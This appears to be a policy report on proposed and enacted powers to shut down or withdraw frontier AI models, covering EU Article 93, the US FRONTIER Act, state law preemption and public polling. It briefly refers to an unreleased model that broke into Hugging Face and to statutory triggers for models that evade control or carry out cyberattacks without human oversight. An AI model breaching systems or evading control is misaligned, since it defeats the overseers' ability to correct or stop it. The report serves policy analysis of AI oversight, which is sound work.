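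Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers now say that they cannot deliver those rules on their own. With a Commons majority, they could still pass a shutdown power within months, but nothing they said in the autumn suggested that they planned to.

### What Article 93 allows

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask such a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum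 would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine in the House bill.

The Commission has broad discretion to ask for a model's withdrawal. It can do so "where necessary and appropriate", without declaring an emergency or finding that anyone has been harmed. The same article separately lets it demand safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model, which can lead to an evaluation.

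Article 93 is a kind of standby power, but its drafters did not design it for an emergency lasting hours. A company normally has a right to be heard first, and the Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer to fix the problem. Because the power applies to models on the European market, it would be of little use against an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. It also would not let the Commission close a data center.

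The Cabinet Office's objection applies here too, since a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in California.

### How the European power passed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modeled it on the EU's product safety laws, which already let officials withdraw dangerous toys and machines from sale. The first draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, persuaded many legislators that it needed them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the companies that develop such models.

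More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, signed a letter that month warning that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the kind of threat that worries Reynolds, saying the company might leave Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the remark within days, and the company stayed.

The most serious opposition came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they circulated a joint paper rejecting binding rules for general-purpose models and proposing that companies follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The three countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population, more than the 35 percent needed to block a law, but a blocking group must also include at least four governments, so they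 needed one more.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, but only those with the most capable models would have to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies could show compliance by following a code of practice, and developers who published their models openly would be exempt from some duties. At the time, probably only one or two American companies had models above the 10²⁵-operation threshold, so the heaviest rules did not immediately affect Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

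Ambassadors from all 27 EU governments approved the AI Act in February 2024. The European Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and governments gave their final approval in May. By the test in the opening section, no disaster triggered the law, which passed more than two years before the Hugging Face breach. It is the clearest example so far of legislators creating a power to take an advanced AI model off the market before such a model had done large-scale harm.

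The vote is weak evidence that legislators supported the withdrawal power in particular. The public arguments were mostly about everyday duties, the ban on certain uses of AI and police use of facial recognition. Few legislators would have rejected the whole act over one paragraph on withdrawal, especially since product law had contained similar powers for decades.

The European Commission's power to order the withdrawal of a general-purpose AI model appears to be in force. The EU AI Act's rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. An amendment adopted in between postponed some of the act's duties, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes that delay as applying to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies have until August 2027 to make models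 released before August 2025 comply. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Power | Who receives the order | What it can require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | Data centers in Britain | Shut down the center or an AI system in it | No vote; ministers opposed it |
| Vendor-related directions | British organizations that support essential activities | Stop using, remove or disable a product | Proposed by ministers; bill not law on 30 November |
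| October amendment | Developers whose models essential services use | Accept inspections and run tests | Proposed by ministers; bill not law on 30 November |
| Article 93 | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Law, apparently in force since August |

British ministers mainly blamed jurisdiction, because the leading developers are American. But most of them were American in 2023 too, and the EU legislated anyway. The EU has a market of about 450 million people, against Britain's 70 million, so a company would lose more by leaving it. That makes the British worry more reasonable, though it may still be exaggerated. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has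 no frontier AI law, so its delays must have other causes. The AI Act accounts for at most roughly the four-point difference between Britain and the EU, since other European laws also cause delays.

The way the powers were packaged fits the outcomes better. The Commission's power was part of a law that governments wanted to finish, and it went by the familiar name of withdrawal, so nobody had to defend it separately. NC12 came from a backbencher, and the press called it a kill switch from the start. But the cyber bill was also a large package, and ministers could have included a shutdown power in it as easily as they included vendor-related directions. The outcomes differed partly because of who put the powers forward, as with the American grid law of 2015.

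Belief in the danger does not explain the difference between Britain and the EU, and if anything would suggest the opposite outcome. Three of the EU's largest governments opposed binding rules for advanced models only months before approving them, and many members of the European Parliament cared more about discrimination and surveillance. Burnham warned of systems that could build themselves without human control, but still did not ask for a power to stop one. His ministers seem to doubt that a British order would work and to fear what it would cost. A government that accepts the risk can still reject a shutdown law for these reasons.

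The two cases differ in too many other ways to show which explanation is right. The EU acted in 2023 and 2024, when AI companies were smaller and less important to the economy, and before the Trump administration returned to office and began pressing other countries not to regulate American technology companies. European governments also already had a draft law when ChatGPT appeared, while Britain had to add AI to a bill about something else. If the Commission uses Article 93 against an American developer, the response will show much more clearly whether a country without its own frontier developers can enforce such an order.

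British ministers object that a country without frontier developers can do little alone. This objection has little force in Washington, because most of the leading developers and much of their computing power are in the United States. Members of Congress can still argue that a shutdown order would leave Chinese models running, but not that the companies they want to control are outside their jurisdiction. If the ministers are right, the decisions made in Congress and in California matter most.

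## Votes on federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress and California may also come into conflict, because a federal law can override state laws on the same subject (preemption). Neither chamber of Congress has voted on a power to shut down an AI system, but both have voted on preempting state AI laws, and members have fought over preemption several more times without a vote. These fights are the best record of how Congress behaves when party leaders and AI companies disagree with state officials.

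### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package that President Trump had made a priority. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no had she known. A no vote from her would have defeated the package.

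Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the 60-vote cloture requirement but excludes provisions with no real effect on the federal budget. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas kept the moratorium on state AI laws eligible by making it a condition of federal broadband money. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

Much of the resistance came from Republicans in the states. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already written against it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected because her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, and because Congress had not passed the children's online safety bill that she sponsored. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted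 state laws on both subjects. Critics pointed out that a law would lose its exemption if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later.

Blackburn then forced a vote on removing the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in the early hours of 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

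The 99 votes to strike the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to it, since one came from Cruz, who had championed it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defections were enough to defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. Once Blackburn and a few colleagues had turned against it, the other Republicans had no reason to cast an unpopular vote for a measure that was going to fail.

The vote is still useful evidence for sponsors of a shutdown power, because it showed that Republican senators will break with a committee chairman and the largest technology companies over AI when their own states object. But senators didn't have to believe in an AI catastrophe to vote with Blackburn, since the arguments were about children, musicians and the right of states to govern themselves. The 99 also included Rand Paul, who later blocked Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Senators who want to protect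 state powers may also oppose new federal ones.

Senators were also voting to keep existing law. A bill creating a shutdown power would have to overcome the same preference for the status quo, and would need 60 votes to end debate.

### A second attempt and three White House documents

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense authorization bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a single federal standard. Members of both parties objected, and negotiators left preemption out of the final text in December. No recorded vote shows how many members would have accepted it.

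The same defense bill is an obvious vehicle for a shutdown power, but such bills work best for provisions that few people oppose, like the 2015 grid emergency power. Preemption failed twice in 2025 inside bills that Congress badly wanted to pass, because by then governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups were watching for it. An AI "kill switch" has the same problem of being well known, although it has fewer organized opponents in the states.

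On 11 December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their funding from the federal government's $42.5 billion broadband program. Broadband Breakfast reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

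An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Federal lawyers have to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the administration still needed legislation.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the framework called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and would still decide where companies can build data centers and how state governments use AI.

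The security order that Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking ability of new models before release. Broadband Breakfast describes the order as a retreat from stricter oversight. It gave officials no new power to stop a model, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic instead.

### The state laws at stake

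Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

| State law | What large frontier developers must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
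| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish similar documents; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish similar documents; hire independent auditors | Passed in 2026 |

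None of these duties includes obeying a shutdown order, partly because governors insisted on milder laws. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, the shutdown-mechanism bill that Newsom had vetoed. New York's legislature originally voted to bar companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that clause away before signing. Both states enacted a law only after dropping the provision closest to a shutdown power. The president could make the same demand of sponsors in Congress.

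### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

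The draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. DLA Piper, a law firm, thought the draft could displace all three frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI images.

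In return, large developers would face federal duties much like those in the state laws, but with stronger enforcement. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and admit licensed auditors every six months. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers, would have $300 million over three years to enforce the rules. The auditing and disclosure duties would expire along with preemption unless Congress renewed them.

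Under the draft, an official could have fined a company for hiding a danger from its auditors but could not have ordered it to switch off the dangerous model.

### One standard or fifty

Supporters of a national standard argue that AI models cross state lines as soon as companies release them, so fifty sets of rules would burden companies without making anyone safer. In an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office about a later version of the bill, California Democrat Scott Peters praised uniform standards over a fifty-state patchwork. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, reports the related argument that consistent rules help innovation.

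The patchwork argument is weak for the three frontier laws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that their transparency provisions are substantially identical, so a company that complies with California's has done most of the work of complying with the others. The argument would become stronger if California adopted its officials' November recommendations.

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, makes a better case for federal law, based on federal capacity. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, the federal government will have to respond, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in days or months. He wants it to start now with routine work such as writing audit rules. Illinois, for example, lets companies hire and pay their own auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, so auditors could end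 up competing to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who were too lenient.

California can require a company to publish a safety framework but has little control over its quality. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework.

Despite all this, Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to read "specifically regulating" to cover any state law whose main effect was to change how companies develop models, whatever the law called itself. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule on meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that reading, the draft would also displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse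 material, and perhaps several states' rules on children's chatbots.

Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. State legislatures have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expected them to respond as the dangers became harder to deny. A three-year freeze would have stopped them in 2027, 2028 and 2029, while Congress might treat the subject as settled. He wanted Congress to displace state laws one subject at a time, and only where it provided a federal equivalent.

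This argument applies directly to shutdown powers. The draft would probably have prevented California from ordering a developer to stop training a dangerous model, while giving the federal government no power to do so either.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft. They announced the FRONTIER Act on 21 July and introduced it two days later, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

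Section 8 of the new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The sponsors finished their summary on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so that disclosure cannot have prompted the section. The June order against Anthropic is a more likely cause, because the draft that preceded it had no such power.

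The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. No one needs to have been hurt yet. This trigger is close to the compromise in Anthropic's leaked draft. It would let officials act earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would, but it would cover fewer incidents.

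The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings.

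A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days, then let the provisional order lapse without a judge ever examining the reasons. The secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, which limits the abuse, but members who fear misuse would probably want a judge involved sooner.

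They would have more reason to like another clause, absent from the AI Kill Switch Act, that would make Section 8 the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. An administration could get around the clause by using export controls and giving a different reason, such as a lesser security flaw. Still, a member who disliked the Anthropic order could vote for this bill as a limit on presidential power.

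The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verifiers, who would have to warn the secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could ignore the warning, but would have trouble explaining that after a disaster. Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day and, for willful violations, up to ten years in prison. Unlike electricity companies under the grid law, developers that obeyed an order would have no protection from customer lawsuits.

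### What states would lose under the new bill

The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. A state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", which would leave the courts to decide whether the act preempts them.

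Shutdown orders are not among the three areas, and the clause that makes Section 8 exclusive binds only federal officials. As introduced in July, the bill therefore seems to let California create a shutdown power, but it would block much of the testing and reporting that would help the state decide when to use it. A developer might also argue that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme.

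The narrower ban has two drawbacks for states. It has no expiry date, while the June ban would have ended after three years. It would also start at once, although developers would have a year to publish federal safety frameworks and longer to hire verifiers. For months, California could not enforce a law that companies already obey, and no equivalent would be in force. Delaying preemption until the federal duties began would close this gap without burdening companies much.

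The change won over some critics. According to Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, and Nat Purser of the auditing nonprofit AVERI called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and to the sponsors' removal of whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, on LessWrong, warned that Congress would replace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive court review.

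### Trading preemption for a shutdown power

The FRONTIER Act offers a trade in which members who want preemption would get it immediately, and members who worry about catastrophe would get federal duties and a standby power.

The trade suits members who doubt the danger, since they expect nobody to use the power. Members who take the danger seriously face a harder choice, because they would give up state laws that already work in exchange for a power held by a secretary they may not trust. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. A skeptical secretary is unlikely to misuse a shutdown power, but is also unlikely to use it in time.

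The central question is how much preemption to include. In a hypothetical Senate, 45 members want a shutdown power and dislike preemption, 35 want preemption and dislike a shutdown power, and 20 would vote against either. Neither measure could get 60 votes alone, but a combined bill might.

| State laws the combined bill would displace | Votes from the 45 | Votes from the 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
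| None | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Frontier-safety laws only | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| All laws on AI development | 15 | 33 | 48 |

Only a bill with limited preemption would pass, and losing a single vote on either side would defeat it. Broad preemption would drive away legislators who care about safety, while a bill without any would offer nothing to those who want preemption.

Blackburn's record suggests that preemption paired with federal safety requirements could attract votes. After killing the moratorium, she drafted a bill that would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In exchange, the bill would require federal safety protocols, transparency reports and regular reporting to the Department of Homeland Security, according to her office's summary. Her 2025 vote was evidently against giving up state laws for nothing in return, which is also how Bullock describes the moratorium.

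It is harder to tell whether companies and their allies would concede much in exchange for narrow preemption. The state frontier laws are light, and companies already comply with California's. A tougher state law would give them more reason to want preemption. Car makers fought federal pollution rules in the early 1960s but accepted them once California had set its own standards and other states looked likely to follow. If California enacts a shutdown power in 2027, frontier developers may prefer a federal one with fixed time limits and ask Congress to displace California's. Sponsors in Congress would then have much more to offer companies in exchange for their support.

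Preemption could also reduce the risk of a veto, because Trump has repeatedly asked for it. It could help a shutdown power become law, as the Defense Production Act renewal did for price controls in 1970. Without preemption, a shutdown bill would have to win Trump's signature on its own merits or two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

A bill that pairs a shutdown power with preemption risks opposition from governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups. They have little objection to an emergency order against a rogue model, but they have organized against preemption at least twice. Like the 2012 cybersecurity bill, a future FRONTIER Act could fail over something other than its emergency power. Members might reject it for preempting state law before seriously debating the shutdown power in Section 8, and commentators might wrongly conclude that Congress had rejected that power.

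Sponsors could limit this risk by writing Section 8 so that it can stand alone. The section depends on the rest of the bill for its definitions and for the verifiers' warnings, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order under it without the auditing rules or preemption.

### Preemption in December 2026

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face breach (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan revised their bill in November, which left them only weeks to pass it.

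Republicans could not enact preemption while they controlled both chambers and the presidency, and from January they will control only the presidency. Trahan took a risk by working with Obernolte while House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda. The Democrats' AI commission said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A Democratic version would probably preempt less state law and require more of companies, which would make it easier to pass in the House but harder to win 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

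For now, state law stands. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the current Congress ends.

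## Public opinion and party divisions

According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, a policy Congress keeps fighting over. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. In the same survey, 86 percent of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, a figure Lieu and Moran quoted when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

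### What the 86 percent agreed to

The institute, a think tank that favors stronger oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels that people sign up to join. It asked whether they agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Six percent disagreed and 9 percent were unsure. Agreement was 88 percent among Democrats, 86 percent among independents and 83 percent among Republicans. The reported margin of error, 4.2 points either way, is about what a random sample of 540 people would give. The margin is wider for each party, so the five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could easily be chance.

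The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. In most of its policy questions, the institute asked respondents to choose between two approaches and gave the strongest objection to each. The off-switch question gave a single statement and no drawback, and people tend to agree with such statements. Elsewhere in the survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the question. Mentioning that a shutdown might cut off a hospital would probably lower the 86 percent, though probably not below half.

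The question also didn't specify who would operate the switch or how. In their announcement, Lieu and Moran described the result as support for requiring "this exact kind" of capability. That is fair for the part of their bill that binds companies, but the result is no evidence about the part that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders. The interviews ended the day before the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic, so respondents had not seen the government force a model offline.

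### Who should hold the switch

No major 2026 poll seems to have covered whether a federal official should be able to order an AI system shut down. But voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent, and mandatory review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, according to the AI Policy Institute. Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favored a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. RAND researcher Caridi-Doyle found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems in a nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults.

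Their confidence in the government is much lower. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports that 63 percent of voters in an early 2026 Fox News poll doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes an earlier Fox poll that found little agreement about who should regulate it, with only 11 percent choosing the president. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked adults who should decide how the technology develops, and they put international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientists ahead of the companies.

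In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Together, these answers suggest that people want somebody outside the companies to have a say, but aren't eager for it to be a politician. That is another argument for having an independent panel confirm shutdown orders.

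### Fear of AI, and support for a pause

Politico published a poll on 16 September, after the summer's incidents. According to Frazier and Klaassen, six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted development paused. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the first figure as about two-thirds. Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), overstates the result, since a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

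Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University reported that 38 percent of adults were very concerned that future AI might threaten human survival and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers models that help people make weapons, so it comes closer to matching what most adults fear than the AI Kill Switch Act's power does.

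Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a temporary ban on more powerful systems beat having no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but lost to mandatory standards by 66 to 21. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 30 percent chose to stop development until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow it down. Yet 68 percent of voters backed the Sanders/Casar bill for a pause, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Sponsors and opponents can therefore both cite favorable polls, since measured support for a pause ranges from about a fifth to two-thirds. When pollsters offer a middle option, it usually wins, which is encouraging for a standby power because such a power falls between a pause and no rules at all.

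The summer's near misses do not seem to have changed public opinion much. In February, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In October, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast, according to AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which describes a poll by AP and the research group NORC. Those polls worded the question differently, but Quinnipiac University asked the same question in March and September and also found little change. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life. The Hugging Face breach may have been a focusing event, but more for specialists and some legislators than for the public.

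### How much voters care

In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI. So more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction cared more about other issues. Most of the 6 percent who named AI must have had some other concern.

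Jobs are probably the AI issue that worries voters most. In March, 79 percent of 6,594 people surveyed by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. Research published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, also found that voters leaned toward worrying more about economic disruption than about loss of human control. A shutdown power would not address layoffs or wages.

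Polls that ask only about AI give a very different impression. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the House bill, told Giella that the group had found just before the November election that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Almost any sensible policy does well on questions like these, because respondents don't have to give anything up for it.

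The 6 percent figure is more useful to a member of Congress, who would lose few votes by opposing a shutdown bill in a normal year and would face real blame only after a disaster. The survey predates the Hugging Face breach, and AI has been in the news far more since. But even after an autumn of warnings, AI did not seem to decide votes in November outside some local races and ballot measures, according to an analysis by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

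### Where the parties differ

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is small on some questions and large on others. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) asked adults whether AI was advancing too quickly. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July on whether there was too little regulation (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It recruits its panel by random selection, so its figures are more reliable than those from panels anyone can join. *Trump and AI* reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September.

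| Source | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Wants a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Puts safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | There is too little regulation | 80% | 58% | 22 |
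| AP, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

Republicans and Democrats agree most when the question is about a goal. Whether there is "too little regulation" is partly a judgment on the current administration, which Republicans may be reluctant to criticize. YouGov and AP asked almost the same question four months apart, and the gap between the parties was much wider in October. Between the two polls, President Trump publicly rejected any slowdown, which may have swayed some Republicans, but differences in the pollsters' methods could also explain the wider gap. If Trump did sway them, Republican support for a shutdown power could also fall once he opposed a particular bill.

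Republican voters are far from united behind the president on AI, though. In the September poll, 40 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. In Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), published in May, Trump voters split 42 percent to 42 on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and only 13 percent wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

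Republican officeholders are visibly divided. Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, and Cruz championed the moratorium on state laws while Hawley sought mandatory federal testing. Moran and Maloy are cosponsoring shutdown bills that their party's leaders have not endorsed. AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Trump should "summon everyone together" at the White House, and shied away from having Congress take the lead.

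Democrats mostly agree that Congress should act but disagree about how. Sanders and Casar want to halt advanced development, Lieu wants a standby emergency power, and Trahan was willing to give up some state laws in exchange for federal rules. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive action now" in September and put Lieu's bill on the agenda of a caucus meeting.

Neither party has much to lose by moving first. In an April Fox News poll, 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Few adults in AP's October poll thought either party had an advantage. That gives both parties a reason to compete for the issue, but it can also make their leaders reluctant to share credit.

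### The arguments each side uses

Supporters of the House bill describe it mainly as a matter of national security and human control. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute calls the ability to deactivate dangerous systems "a national security necessity". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wants people to keep "both hands firmly on the wheel". Polls suggest that both arguments persuade people, though somewhat different audiences. About eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, told AP that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, more Republicans than Democrats favored government national-security testing (65 to 56 percent) and cybersecurity requirements (71 to 65 percent).

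Child safety has the best record in Congress, where the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House with two votes against. But the harms it covers happen every day and call for standing rules, so an emergency shutdown order would do little for parents. Sponsors could use child-safety provisions to win more members' support for a larger bill, but they would find it hard to argue for the shutdown power itself on those grounds.

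Opponents most often cite competition with China, but the public does not seem to find that argument very persuasive when weighed against safety. In Fox's December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent of adults would keep safety rules even if they slowed AI development, while 9 percent would put speed first. Gallup ran that survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank set up to help the United States compete with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result. Still, Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, and emergency powers legislation would need Republican votes.

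The charge of government overreach is probably stronger against a shutdown power than against any other AI rule. Opponents can point to low confidence in federal regulators, the June order against Anthropic and the 2010 cybersecurity bill that became known as an "internet kill switch." Members of Congress can make this argument without denying that AI is dangerous.

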